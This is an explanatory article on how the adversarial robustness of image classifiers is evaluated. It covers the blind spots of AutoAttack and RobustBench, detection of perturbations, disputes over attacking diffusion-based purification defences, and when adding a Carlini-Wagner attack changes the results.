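Designers know in advance which attacks AutoAttack contains, so they can, without being dishonest, select a defence that happens to resist them. Suppose a designer tries 20 variants of a method, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%. AutoAttack overestimates 19 of them by one point and the other by eight. The designer sees only the scores, so they publish the variant that scored 58%.

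Croce and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks because they recognise the danger. Results for the leading models of 2020 and 2021 give limited reassurance. Their designers had also used another strong attack, MultiTargeted, and including it lowered the best three scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. But MultiTargeted works in much the same way as AutoAttack's ratio attack, so a defence that stopped one might also stop the other.

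The warning based on Square Attack has a similar limit. It appears only when Square Attack succeeds, so a defence that defeats both gradient-based attacks and random search triggers no warning.

Attacks can also be overfitted to the models they are tested on. Croce and colleagues note that researchers often test new attacks on the same two adversarially trained models. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the best two attacks differed by 0.03 points, too little to establish which is better in general. The Model Zoo makes it easier to test attacks on a wider selection of models.

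### Small images and a single budget

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the usual CIFAR-10 test gives little information about practical use. They attacked networks trained without defences, then tried to detect the altered images. Their detector computes how strongly each spatial frequency appears in an image and gives these values to a simple classifier. The table shows the share of all images for which the attack succeeded and went undetected. The ImageNet columns use photographs reduced to 32 or 64 pixels in width.

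| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 pixels | ImageNet, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 43% | 48% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 53% | 53% | 48% |

All three attacks fooled the undefended classifier on every image. The detector caught nearly all of AutoAttack's examples but did little better than guessing on those from the other two. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong and that results on small images may not carry over to larger ones.

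Perturbation size largely explains the difference in detection. A fixed-budget attack gains nothing by staying well inside its budget, and changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, about ten times the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed on their undefended network. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller budgets and report that other attacks still did better under detection. But none of their attacks took the detector into account, and many detectors fail against attacks that do. Their result shows that AutoAttack's examples are easy to detect, but it doesn't settle whether all useful perturbations of up to 8/255 are.

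They also tested only ordinary networks, whereas RobustBench ranks networks trained to resist attacks. Attacking those networks usually requires a larger change to the input, so the Carlini-Wagner examples might also become easier to detect.

The objection about deployment is harder to answer. Croce and colleagues accept that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, where an attacker may rotate an image or put a sticker on an object. Comparing two models at one perturbation budget also can't show whether their ranking would reverse at another.

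*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the criticism and gives another reason for not using AutoAttack as its main test: the suite reduced nearly every model without robust training to below 10% accuracy, leaving little to compare. The study used the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent instead. Keeping AutoAttack with a smaller perturbation budget would have been safer, because a weaker attack can create differences in scores by missing more adversarial examples on some models than on others.

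### The dispute over diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps, and a defender can use one to clean images. The defence adds random noise to drown out the attacker's perturbation, has the diffusion model remove the noise, then passes the result to the classifier. RobustBench excludes this defence because it is random. Its long chain of steps also causes the same difficulty as an optimisation loop.

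If the cleaning takes 100 steps, and the attacker runs 100 iterations and averages 20 random draws at each, then attacking one image takes 200,000 forward passes through the diffusion model and as many backward passes. A straightforward program must also keep the intermediate results of all 100 steps in memory to compute each gradient. Many evaluations have therefore used approximate gradients that take less computation, and the dispute is mainly about how much those evaluations overstated robustness.

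#### Approximate gradients

The DiffPure defence was first evaluated with the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the gradient instead of storing every step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) points out that the reconstructed gradients aren't exact, and that later studies found much lower robustness with stronger attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites a re-evaluation that found that the robustness gains from diffusion models had been overestimated.

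Another shortcut is Athalye and colleagues' stand-in technique, which here computes the gradient as if cleaning left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works poorly against diffusion-based cleaning. The stand-in is nearly right for JPEG compression and blurring, which change an image only slightly, but diffusion models make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the gradient no longer matches what the defence does.

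*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. One attack replaced the purifier with a separate neural network when computing gradients. At a budget of 8/255, it left accuracy at 69% on 100 images, which was no more effective than adding random noise. A second attack ran 100 iterations of projected gradient descent on 64 correctly classified images and left a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, or nine images. It took two days on two A100 graphics processors.

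The low figure also needs careful interpretation. *Keep It Real* notes that the purifier's randomness can cause errors on images that the model otherwise classifies correctly. If an image counts as broken after one error at any iteration, many images can count as broken by chance alone. Even without an attack, an image that the defence gets wrong 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one error in 100 tries. A fair test would run the same number of tries on unattacked images and report that accuracy beside the accuracy under attack.

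#### Exact gradients and what they leave open

The MEFA framework computes exact gradients through the whole cleaning process, with memory use that doesn't grow with the number of steps. It combines these gradients with projected gradient descent and averages over random draws. Memory use is therefore no longer a reason to approximate the gradients, though computing time still is. The framework also can't determine what counts as the model's answer when two runs on the same image give different labels.

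Designers of new purifiers have acted on much of the criticism. *NADD* (2026) proposes a purifier and tests it with averages over 20 random draws. It rejects an earlier evaluation that hid the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker, because a white-box attacker would have them. But it uses the adjoint method where exact gradients are too computationally demanding. Its results are therefore more credible than those from a test with a poor substitute for the gradients, but a more exact attack could still lower the reported robustness.

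There is good evidence that early evaluations overstated how much robustness purification adds. It doesn't establish how robust the best purifiers are, because the attacks still differ in their gradients, number of draws and rule for success. This supports RobustBench's decision to leave purifiers out, since a single AutoAttack score could rank one far too high. But it also means readers can't use the leaderboard to find out whether any purifier beats the best adversarially trained model. Croce and colleagues say they will lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test for these defences appears.

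### What a Carlini-Wagner run adds

For an ordinary deterministic classifier with an L-infinity budget, adding a Carlini-Wagner run to AutoAttack will probably change the measured robust accuracy very little. AutoAttack already includes a similar loss, a minimum-norm attack and a search better suited to L-infinity distance. The extra run is useful in some other cases.

AutoAttack uses its whole perturbation budget, so it can be a weaker test than the Carlini-Wagner attack when a defence rejects images by looking for large changes. In Lorenz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a designer who used only AutoAttack would have reported that no attack got past both the classifier and the detector. The Carlini-Wagner examples got past both on 43% of the images, without any adaptation to the detector.

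The standard suite's ratio loss can also be unusable when a model has few classes. The untargeted version requires a third logit, so it can't be computed for a model that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". With three classes, the untargeted version works but the suite's targeted version doesn't. The Carlini-Wagner margin needs only two classes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also measures the distance to each adversarial example it finds. AutoAttack includes FAB, which looks for the smallest change, but FAB runs only on images that both versions of Auto-PGD failed to break, and the suite reports only whether each attack succeeded within the budget. Running a minimum-norm attack on every image gives the full curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Newer attacks can do this with fewer iterations, so the main reason to choose the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is to compare its distances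 with the many already published. RobustBench has no leaderboard for L0 perturbations, although its maintainers list them as a possible extension.

Raising κ makes the attack more useful on randomised models, where examples just past the decision boundary are as unstable as those FAB produces. The same high-confidence examples can also be used in a transfer test.

A tester checking an L2 claim can save computation by running the Carlini-Wagner attack only on the images that AutoAttack fails to break. Suppose AutoAttack leaves 700 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images unbroken at a distance of 0.5. If the Carlini-Wagner attack then finds adversarial examples within 0.5 for 40 of those 700, the robust accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, and the tester has reason to investigate why AutoAttack missed them.
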